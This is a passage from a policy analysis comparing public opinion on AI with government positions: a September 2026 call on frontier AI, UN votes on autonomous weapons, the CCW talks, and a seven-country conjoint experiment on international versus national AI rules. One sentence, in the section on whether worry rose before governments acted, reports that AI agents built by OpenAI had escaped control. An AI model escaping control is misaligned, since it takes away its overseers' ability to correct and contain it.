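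Ipsos found that between 62% and 67% of people were nervous about AI in each of the six English-speaking countries. Australia, Canada and Ireland signed, while New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. A 5-point range in mood can hardly explain why their positions run from leading support to outright rejection. New Zealand's absence is especially hard to attribute to opinion, since 65% of its public is nervous, 40% is excited, and 58% expect AI to make the country's job market worse within three to five years.

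Whether Brazil and India support the theory that government positions follow public mood depends on the survey question. Brazil is among the most worried countries on Pew's question, so its absence from the list of signatories seems to contradict the theory. On Ipsos's, only 41% of Brazilians are nervous and 52% are excited, so the absence seems to fit. India shows the opposite pattern, with few mainly concerned adults in Pew's 2025 survey but 63% nervous in Ipsos's. Anyone choosing a question after seeing the list could make either country support the theory.

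Other governments don't fit the pattern because they signed although their publics are hopeful. In South Africa 68% of people are excited about AI products, in Türkiye 65% and in Singapore 61%. Excitement in South Africa had risen by 7 points in a year, more than in any other country where Ipsos measured the change. But 53% of South Africans and 58% of Singaporeans are nervous, so at least 19% of people in Singapore must be both excited and nervous. A leader of such a country could sign a text that both promises AI's benefits and asks for safety testing without going against public opinion.

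Germany also doesn't fit the pattern, but for a different reason. Its public is neither very nervous (41%) nor very excited (37%), and excitement fell by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Many Germans seem to lack strong feelings about AI products, so public mood seems unlikely to push Chancellor Friedrich Merz to sign or to stop him.

Neither Pew's nor Ipsos's 2026 survey measured public mood in ten of the signatory countries: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan's signature, for example, is not evidence for or against the theory. The missing data for Norway and Finland matters more, because their leaders started the call. The little evidence about Finns does not suggest unusual alarm, since they were less worried than average about jobs in the survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed.

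### What a signature measures

The call has no legal force, so a prime minister could sign it because a friendly colleague asked, or sign it and still refuse a treaty with inspections.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Støre and Stubb gathered the first signatures quickly, largely through personal contacts. A government that had not signed by 21 September may have refused, asked for changes, or never been contacted.

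If the missing governments include some that would gladly have signed, the comparison understates the true relationship. Average nervousness is 55.1% among Ipsos's nine signatories and 48.6% among the other 23 countries, a gap of about 6.5 points. Suppose that five of the 23 were willing but not reached in time, and that their publics were as nervous, on average, as the signatories'. The 18 unwilling ones would then average

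(23 × 48.6 − 5 × 55.1) / 18 ≈ 46.8

and the gap would be about 8 points.

The way the leaders gathered signatures could also exaggerate the relationship between public worry and signing. If Støre and Stubb mostly phoned close allies, and those allies tend to have worried publics, countries with more worried publics would be more likely to sign even if no leader had considered public opinion. We can't tell from the list alone which error is larger.

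A better measure would be a commitment that requires some sacrifice, such as ratifying a treaty that restricts frontier AI, or funding an inspectorate and opening national laboratories to it. No such treaty exists, so the comparison can only show which governments were willing to sign an appeal. Some of the most willing signatories may be among the least willing to accept binding rules, especially if they have leading AI companies of their own by the time negotiations begin.

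### Did worry rise before governments acted?

The surveys came before the call, so the call cannot have caused the worry they recorded. Ipsos finished on 3 April, and Pew Research Center finished outside the United States on 13 May. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, points out that Pew's interviews ended before the public learned that AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped control. Horváth adds that by September, worry about AI had become much more prominent in public debate. Leaders who signed the call that month may have been responding to a mood that neither survey recorded, or to the incidents themselves, which the call mentions.

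Changes in nervousness over the previous year offer a limited test. Ipsos measured it in both 2025 and 2026 in 29 of its 32 countries, all but China, India and Israel. The median change was 0 points among the nine signatories and −1 among the other 20. Among the signatories, nervousness rose from 47% to 53% in South Africa but fell from 58% to 48% in Türkiye. A surge of worry between the two surveys therefore cannot explain which governments backed the call, although a longstanding high level of worry still might.

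### Research linking opinion to policy

The cross-national surveys described so far compare attitudes with age, income, awareness of AI or other attitudes, but not with what governments do. Ipsos comes closer in an analysis of its 2025 data, which compares how nervous people in each country are about AI with how much they trust their government to regulate it responsibly. Ipsos treats trust as part of the explanation for nervousness and singles out the United States, where trust is low and nervousness is high.

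That analysis is relevant to the theory, but it relates one opinion to another, so we can't use it to predict what a government will do at the UN.

A proper test would need the same survey question asked in many countries over several years, and a record of AI decisions that required governments to give something up. Researchers could check whether policy changed after opinion did within the same country. Comparing each country with itself would remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as region, alliances and the habit of agreeing with pollsters, which could distort a comparison of 32 countries at a single moment.

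## Why do many governments with hopeful publics want a treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most governments with hopeful publics would give up little under a treaty on autonomous weapons, because it would mainly restrict other countries' armies. Nigeria and Ghana did not sign the September 2026 call on frontier AI, but both belong to a West African bloc that has asked for binding rules on these weapons. The governments that vote against such rules include Israel, where the public is hopeful about AI, and the United States, where it is worried. India is the hardest to classify because it now votes for UN resolutions on these weapons but has not agreed that they should lead to a treaty.

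### Rules for one use of AI

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (Nzuzi Esengo, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). This definition covers a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognises, but not one whose pilot steers it and fires its weapons by remote control.

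Borderline cases are harder to classify. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from an Indian defence institute, also counts weapons as autonomous if they need only "limited" intervention by an operator, which might include a drone whose operator has a few seconds to cancel an attack. It took until September 2026 for 128 countries to agree on a text defining these weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

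Autonomous weapons offer a second test of whether public mood explains governments' positions. Nearly every UN member has voted on the issue, so the result depends much less on whom Støre and Stubb phoned. The proposed limits also apply to a use of AI rather than its development. Many supporters favour a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force.

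A company that makes chatbots could ignore a treaty on autonomous weapons. A maker of delivery drones might not be able to, because armed drones use similar navigation and image-recognition software, and the treaty could lead to export checks on some components. But it would cost civilian industry far less than a cap on frontier models would. If governments with hopeful publics resist AI rules to protect the economic benefits of AI, they should have little objection to this treaty. They should resist it, however, if hope makes people and their governments hostile to AI rules in general.

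### Four years of votes

The UN has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Members vote in the autumn in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member, and usually again in the full Assembly in December. The table gives the number of votes for, votes against and abstentions. The country names come from the Assembly votes, except in 2026, when they come from the committee vote on 29 October.

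| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | In Europe: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine. Elsewhere: China, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye |
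| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | – |

Small changes in the vote totals mean little because attendance varies. In 2024, for example, five states that had not voted yes in the committee, including Botswana and Grenada, did so in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

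A yes vote also commits a government to less than it may seem. The 2025 text asked states to finish drafting the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called this a "modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 text was firmer and called for states to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

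In November 2026, the same coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 states that had voted yes a few weeks earlier were not on its list. Some of those states do not belong to the convention under which the talks take place, so they may not have had an occasion to state a position.

The US government supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and opposed those of 2025 and 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* links the wider shift in American votes to the return of President Trump. American public opinion is unlikely to explain the shift, since worry about AI barely changed between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys.

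Some governments want limits on frontier AI but are wary of limits on weapons. Estonia and Latvia, which border Russia, abstained in 2024 but signed the September 2026 call. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained three years in a row, but its foreign minister also signed the call.

A vote on nuclear weapons shows even more clearly that governments consider whom a rule would restrict. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, voted against it, though neither opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution that day.

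### Three regions ask for a treaty

Regional declarations are better evidence than the UN votes that a government wants binding rules, because they include explicit calls for such rules. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration that September. In April 2024, members of the Economic Community of West African States, which include Nigeria and Ghana, made a similar demand in the Freetown Communiqué.

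But these are joint statements, and some of the governments behind them have been more active than others. Of the 31 sponsors of the 2025 resolution, 12 came from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil, Mexico and Colombia. Only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were African. Nigeria was not a sponsor, so the evidence that it wants a treaty is weaker than the evidence that Mexico does.

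The concerns listed in the 2025 resolution help explain why a treaty appeals to countries without advanced arms industries. They include an arms race, a lower threshold for starting conflicts, and the spread of the weapons to "non-State actors". A government fighting armed gangs or insurgents has reason to fear cheap drones that find their own targets. If its own army has no such weapons, it would give up little by accepting a ban.

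That reasoning also fits the other side. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the states that voted no or abstained in 2024 had invested heavily in military AI. Burundi is an exception, since it voted no in 2025 but is not a major military power.

### One objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols that each restrict a type of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia therefore has a veto in the CCW, while in the General Assembly it has only one vote against 163. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

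Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol finished by 2028. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to go faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

On 21 November, the parties adopted neither plan in full. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks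 on new rules within two years* (2026).

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, presented the result as an achievement after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Supporters got a schedule and a drafting task, but each opponent can still block a binding text in 2028 or agree only after weakening it.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Supporters therefore have to choose between strict rules that the strongest armies ignore and looser rules that those armies might accept.

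The strongest military powers have not backed voluntary rules for military AI either. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

### What people think of these weapons

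People can like AI products and still object to machines that choose whom to kill. An Ipsos survey of adults in 28 countries, conducted in late 2020 and published in 2021, found that about three in five opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and one in five supported it. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before ChatGPT and before drones became important in the war in Ukraine.

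Even then, public opposition did not reliably lead governments to want limits. Turks were among the most opposed, yet their government has abstained at the UN. Majorities of Americans and Russians were also opposed.

In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute and the survey company Dynata reported on a newer poll in a few countries. It found that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, with similar results in France and Germany, according to Løvold. The institute campaigns for such a treaty, and people tend to agree with a question about "controlling" weapons, so the exact figure deserves some scepticism. But even if the poll overstated support by 30 points, nearly two-thirds of Britons would be in favour. The British, French and German publics are not especially hopeful about AI, so comparable recent figures for Nigeria, Indonesia or Mexico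 would be more useful here.

### Do hopeful publics go with opposition to limits?

In Pew's 2026 question about daily life, five countries leaned towards excitement. Only one of their governments, Israel's, voted against the Assembly's resolution in December 2025, while those of Bangladesh, Ghana, Nigeria and South Korea neither opposed it nor abstained. Among the four most worried countries, also only one government, that of the US, voted against it.

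Answers to Ipsos's question about nervousness give some support to the idea that hope leads to opposition. Of the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed in 2026, six had voted no or abstained: Israel (where 30% were nervous), Poland (37%), China (40%), Argentina (44%), Türkiye (48%) and the United States (64%). The median share of people who were nervous was 42% in these six countries and 50.5% in the other 26, which presumably voted yes. If votes were unrelated to nervousness, a difference at least this consistent would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

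Six countries are too few to support much of a conclusion. Israel is often at war or close to it, Poland borders Russia and Belarus, and China and Türkiye make and export military drones. Any of these would be reason enough to keep military options open, whatever the public thought of AI products. Where half of adults or fewer were nervous, 13 of 18 governments still supported the resolution, compared with 13 of 14 where a majority was nervous.

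The seven governments that pushed hardest for a treaty in Geneva have publics that differ widely in how nervous they are about AI. Ipsos surveyed five of the seven countries, and the share of people who were nervous ranged from 41% in Brazil to 65% in New Zealand. The median for the five was 51%, compared with 49.5% for all 32 countries in the survey.

A public's general hope about AI therefore makes its government at most slightly more likely to oppose limits that fall mainly on other states' armies. Ghana and Nigeria, which have hopeful publics, did not join the September call, but they did ask for a weapons treaty. This makes it less likely that they stayed away because they dislike binding AI rules on principle.

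### India

India's public seems hopeful about AI on several measures, though not on Ipsos's question about nervousness. India's government voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. In October 2026, five countries opposed the resolution, and India was not among them.

The resolution changed between India's votes, so the votes may not show a gradual conversion. The 2024 text set up talks in New York open to all UN members. Indian diplomats objected that parallel processes duplicated the work of the CCW, which they considered the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2024). The 2025 text did not order any more such talks. The diplomats thanked the sponsors for accommodating their concerns and noted that the CCW group was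 working by consensus "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2025). India had voted for a process in which it has a veto and which need not end in a treaty.

The changes to the text explain India's 2025 vote more directly than public opinion does, and they are the reason the diplomats gave. Indians had also become much more nervous about AI before the vote, however, so the timing would fit a government responding to public worry.

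India accepts that people should remain responsible for the use of force. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025) describes India's policy as support for flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability, shaped partly by "unique security considerations". In November 2026, India again called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

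Indian governments are just as cautious about weapons that contain no AI. In the same 2025 statement, the diplomats explained that India had abstained on the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the defence needs of states with long borders. India also abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty. A year later, India and Israel were the only countries to vote against a resolution on regional control of conventional arms, which passed with 180 votes. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reported that India gave cross-border security as its reason. Pakistan was one of the two countries that had proposed the text. Armed rivals across the border can explain all of these votes, including those on landmines and artillery, which enthusiasm for AI cannot explain. India's economic objections to global AI rules are a separate matter.

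India was also the main exception in Ipsos's 2020–21 online survey, with more people supporting the use of autonomous weapons than opposing it. Indian opinion and policy agreed on this narrower question, but respondents and the government may both simply have been thinking of Pakistan and China.

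## Do people who are hopeful about AI want fewer international rules?

On average, people who are hopeful about AI want less regulation than worried people do, but little evidence suggests that they object more to international rules. In an experiment in seven countries, people who saw AI as a risk cared more about safety than others did, but the two groups differed less over whether rules should be national or international. Indians preferred international rules about as strongly as Germans did, although Indians are much more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The preference for international rules was weak even in the countries that had it, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

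### How the experiment worked

A poll that asks people whether they support international rules on AI gives them no reason to say no. A conjoint experiment instead makes them choose between proposals with randomly assigned features, so international and national proposals are equally likely to have any other feature. If people choose the international proposals clearly more often, it must be because they are international.

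Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reported such an experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels in December 2025. The proposals had three features, with two options for each:

- The aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
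- The rule-maker was either the government or technology firms.
- The level was either national, with each country setting its own rules, or international, with many countries agreeing on them.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short description of the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

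Lundgren and Tallberg express the effect of a feature as a gap. For the level, the gap is the percentage of international proposals that people chose minus the percentage of national proposals that they chose. This differs slightly from the margin of victory when an international proposal meets a national one, because both proposals in a pair could have the same level. There were eight possible proposals (2 × 2 × 2), and the software never paired a proposal with an identical one. Of the seven that could appear beside an international proposal, three were also international and four were national. If *p* is the share of people who choose the international proposal when the other one is national, then

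gap = 4/7 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)), so *p* = 1/2 + 7/8 × gap

A gap of 8 points, for example, would mean that international proposals beat national ones by 57% to 43%.

### Safety mattered more than the level

Across all seven countries, the gap was 12.5 percentage points in favour of safety over innovation, but only 2.9 points each in favour of government over technology firms and international over national rules. By the formula above, safety proposals beat innovation proposals by about 61% to 39%, and international proposals beat national ones by about 53% to 47%.

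People chose the first of the two proposals on the screen 56% of the time and the second 44%, a gap four times as large as the one between international and national rules. This order effect does not bias the results, because the computer assigned the features at random, but it suggests that many people had no strong view on whether rules should be international or national. The ratings also suggest this, since making a proposal international raised its average rating by only 0.06 points on the seven-point scale.

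People's preference for international rules over national ones was strongest for warfare, where the gap was 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. A country can regulate its own employers and police, but its laws cannot stop another country from building autonomous weapons. Governments seem to reason similarly, since far more of them have voted for talks on autonomous weapons than have signed the September 2026 call on frontier AI.

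### Hopeful India and worried Germany

The table shows the experiment's results alongside the share of adults who think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, a measure of hope from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The other columns give gaps in percentage points. A positive number means people favoured the option named first, and the figures in brackets are 95% margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

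| Country | Benefits outweigh risks (%) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69 | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 (±1.3) |
| India | 55 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 (±2.8) |
| South Africa | 51 | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 (±3.1) |
| Brazil | 44 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 (±1.6) |
| Germany | 37 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 (±1.3) |
| United Kingdom | 37 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 (±2.9) |
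| United States | 35 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (±1.3) |

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules.

Hope goes with a weaker preference for safety. Germans favoured safety over innovation by 21 points and Indians by only 3, a lead small enough to be due to chance. But the two publics hardly differed on international rules, where the 1.2-point gap was well within the margin of error. Germans were more worried than Indians on the Melbourne and Pew questions, while Indians were more nervous on Ipsos's. Whichever question we use, the difference in mood did not lead to a difference over who should make the rules.

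Leaving out China reverses the overall pattern. Across all seven countries, the correlation between hope about AI and the preference for international rules is −0.39, meaning that more hopeful publics tended to favor such rules less. Among the other six countries, it is +0.79. Seven countries are too few to show which pattern is closer to the truth in the rest of the world.

Germans and Americans make a cleaner comparison because nearly equal shares of them think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and both favour safety by a wide margin. Yet Germans preferred international rules by 3.8 points more than Americans did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers, the United States and China, see less to gain from international governance. Other differences between Germans and Americans, including their experience of the EU,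 could also explain the gap.

When asked in general whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale. China's result therefore does not mean that hopeful people reject regulation; Chinese respondents wanted their own government to regulate AI. India had the lowest average, at 4.8, still in favor of regulation.

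The governments of China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, take positions that do not closely match these public preferences. China's government supports UN oversight of AI in principle, but its public leaned towards national rules. The US government rejects international control, although the American public was evenly divided between national and international rules and strongly favoured safety.

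### Does worry lead individuals towards international rules?

Before showing respondents any proposals, Lundgren and Tallberg asked them whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society. They predicted that people who answered "risk" would prefer safety more strongly, and the results confirmed this. They made no such prediction about international rules. They note in their supplement that seeing AI as a risk made less difference to people's choices between government and firms, or between national and international rules.

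The experiment therefore supports only part of the chain from public mood to government policy. After allowing for age, education, income, country and several attitudes, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point question about whether AI requires regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity. Worried people were more likely to want regulation and to want it to put safety first, but not clearly more likely to want other countries to help write it. These links, including the one with safety, are correlations, because the experiment randomly varied the proposals but not how worried people were.

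Another question helps test whether people who are worried about AI want international rules. Respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it had to give up some sovereignty. Those who saw AI as a risk were very slightly less likely to agree (a correlation of −0.09), and worry accounted for less than 1% of the variation in answers. The correlation pools all seven countries, so it may partly reflect differences between them. Indians, for example, are both relatively hopeful about AI and relatively keen on cooperation.

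People's attitudes to international cooperation predicted their support for international AI rules better than their attitudes to AI did. People who would give up some sovereignty to solve global problems clearly preferred international rules, while those who would not had essentially no preference between national and international rules. Those with more confidence in the UN leaned slightly further towards international rules. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ much. Voters' views on climate agreements or the UN might therefore tell a government more about whether they would accept an AI treaty than their views on AI would.

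Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that they reduced AI regulation to three features with two options each, that their seven countries cannot represent every kind of country, and that they measured opinion only once. The survey came before the incidents of 2026 that prompted the September call. Preferences over AI rules could change after such events, much as opinion on nuclear power has changed after accidents.

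The samples have weaknesses too. Dynata's panels included too few people with little education, especially in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, so the researchers gave some respondents' answers more weight. In India, some answers counted more than 17 times as much as the average one. More than half of Indian respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions carefully. But preferences were slightly stronger when the researchers included only people who passed, so careless answers probably made preferences look weaker than they are.

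The questions also don't closely match the September call. They did not mention frontier AI, a pause in development, foreign inspectors or penalties for breaking the rules. A respondent could choose an "international level" proposal while imagining anything from technical standards to a treaty.

### Why three in four people agree with international law

Support for international rules looks much higher when people do not have to choose. When the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked whether international law and regulation should govern AI systems, 76% agreed, 15% were neutral and 9% disagreed. The study covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. Agreement ranged from 60% to 86% across countries.

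These figures come from questions that let people support every option. Besides international law, 71% supported joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators, 69% regulation by their own government or existing regulators, 65% regulation by the industry itself, and 64% a new independent regulator. The five shares add up to 345%, so people supported about three and a half of the five options on average. People who want AI companies, their national government and international law all to regulate AI haven't said what should happen when these conflict.

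India's results show that support for international law on AI may reveal little about demand for rules. Only 48% of Indians agreed that AI regulation is needed, the lowest share among the 47 countries. But at least 60% of people in every country supported international law on AI, so at least 12% of Indians supported it without agreeing that AI needs regulation. They may have thought the question was whether international law is an acceptable way to regulate AI if somebody must.

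Public support for international AI rules looks weaker when respondents can choose national rules instead. In the Melbourne study, at least 60% of Americans and 60% of Chinese people agreed with international law on AI. But when Lundgren and Tallberg offered a national alternative a year later, respondents chose the international proposal only about 50% of the time in the United States and 46% in China. Nearly all British respondents backed a treaty on AI weapons in the Future of Life Institute's poll, which also offered no alternative. In the experiment, British respondents chose international over national rules about 53% of the time, averaged over the three areas.

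Changes over time cast more doubt on the idea that hope reduces demand for regulation. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%. In Brazil it fell from 71% to 44%. If hope reduced demand for regulation, that demand should have grown, but the share who thought regulation was needed stayed at 71%. Two years may be too short for one attitude to affect the other, and the question was about regulation in general rather than international rules.

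Hope may matter more for how urgent new rules seem. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 73% of Indians, 70% of Nigerians and 69% of Chinese people considered existing laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 29% of Americans. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a majority thought AI was already regulated too much. These opinions rest on little knowledge, because 83% of people across the 47 countries surveyed knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Still, people who think the present rules are good enough have little reason to press their government for a treaty, even if they would accept one.

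### Whom would people trust to regulate AI?

People who are worried about AI tend to trust their own country less to regulate it, and they also have less trust in foreign powers to do so. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports 2025 results from 25 countries. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it effectively, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 58% of the excited group trusted the United States to do so, compared with 30% of the concerned group. The same pattern appeared for the United States in 19 countries and for China in 15.

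This finding is the opposite of what we would expect if hopeful people feared foreign interference in AI more than others do. But trusting a foreign regulator doesn't necessarily mean wanting strict international rules. A Brazilian who is enthusiastic about AI might trust the United States to regulate it because American rules are likely to be light.

People's trust in a foreign power to regulate AI can depend heavily on their opinion of that power. In Türkiye, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the shares were 55% and 21%. When respondents base their answers about AI rules on their view of the United States or China, those answers reflect their opinions on foreign policy more than their opinions on AI.

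In 2025, 53% of people in the median country trusted the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU's figure was close to the 55% that Axios reports for people's trust in their own country. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). However, about a third or fewer of Brazilians, Argentinians and Mexicans trusted the EU.

In 2026, a median of 43% of people across seven middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI, while 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU, according to a Pew survey reported by The News International. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than the United States or the EU.

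These medians do not show that the whole world now prefers China as a regulator, because the Chinese state broadcaster's report, CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), mentions only 12 of the 37 countries and regions surveyed. The medians for 2025 and 2026 also come from different groups of countries, so we can't read the difference between 27% and 43% as a rise in trust. The 2025 survey included many rich countries, and found that only 7% of Japanese people and 13% of Americans trusted China. But more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia that year.

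Some of China's lead probably comes from its improved reputation rather than anything it has done about AI. By July 2026, people in most of the countries Pew surveyed saw China more positively than the United States (Miner, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*). Pew's Moira Fagan linked the trust figures to warmer views of China in many middle-income countries over the previous year. The polling company Public First found that most people thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but that China trailed on trust (Constantin, 2026, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*).

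None of the three powers had the trust of half the public in the median middle-income country. A new institution that looked like a Chinese, American or European project would therefore struggle to win support there, even among people who like the idea of common rules. A body controlled jointly by many countries might do better, although Pew did not ask about one in either question.

### Support when rules have a price

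The experiment includes one trade-off, because a proposal could aim at safety or innovation but not both. Adding up the estimated effects for each country predicts how often its people would choose any combination of features. Two combinations are especially useful here, both with the government as rule-maker: a national rule to protect people's safety and an international rule to promote innovation.

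| Country | National rule for safety | International rule for innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 61% | 44% |
| United States | 60% | 43% |
| India | 50% | 52% |
| All seven countries | 56% | 47% |

Each percentage shows how often people would pick that proposal over the others in the experiment, not how often they would pick it in a direct choice between these two. Germans would give up international rules for safety. Indians were about equally likely to choose either proposal, and the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

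The Indian result shows why people who prefer international rules do not necessarily want limits. Countries could agree on rules that share computing power, standardise products or open markets, and a hopeful person has good reason to want those. That person might strongly support international cooperation on AI and still dislike a cap on the capability of new models. If a survey question mentions only "international rules", their answer counts as support for both cooperation and a cap.

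Respondents who were unwilling to give up sovereignty for international cooperation had almost no preference for international AI rules, so much of the support comes from people who already accept that trade-off in general. Jobs could also matter, since the prospect of new ones weakened demand for strict workplace rules in the survey that Sacchi and Buzzelli described.

A government therefore has little reason to infer from its people's hope about AI that they would reject international rules, or from their worry that they would insist on them. But neither the experiment nor the Melbourne study tested the drawbacks that governments would argue about in negotiations. Researchers could test these by adding features to a conjoint experiment, such as a one-year delay before people can use new models, the right of foreign inspectors to enter national laboratories, or the refusal of China or the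 United States to join. International proposals have an average advantage of only 2.9 points, which such drawbacks could erase. If a delay reduced support more in Nigeria or India than in Canada or Australia, hope about AI would matter as a reason to reject rules that people would support without the delay.

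## What do governments mean when they say global rules would hold back development?

Most developing-country governments that raise development in talks about AI object to rules that others write, duties they cannot afford to carry out, and their own lack of computing power, rather than to binding limits as such. Those objections are compatible with limits on frontier AI that apply to the companies that build it. India is more reluctant than most to accept such limits. The United States also argues that rules would hold back growth, but it wants to protect its lead rather than catch up.

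Officials tend to treat three claims as one: that rules slow growth in poorer countries, that rules written by a few states lock in those states' lead, and that rules intrude on national sovereignty. A concession that addresses one claim may not address the others.

### Rules could cost poorer countries growth

This argument needs three premises:

1. AI would raise incomes in poorer countries.
2. International rules would make AI more expensive there, slower to arrive or harder to develop.
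3. The lost income would be worth more than the harm the rules prevent.

Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group of 77 (G77), warned that global rules could hold back development at a May 2026 meeting to prepare the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it said it wanted rules to "support, rather than constrain, development pathways". In a second G77 speech five days later, it opposed "standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". It did not estimate how much any rule would reduce growth.

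The worry is reasonable, because complying with a rule can cost a small company as much as a large one. A $200,000 audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion and 20% for a start-up that takes in $1 million.

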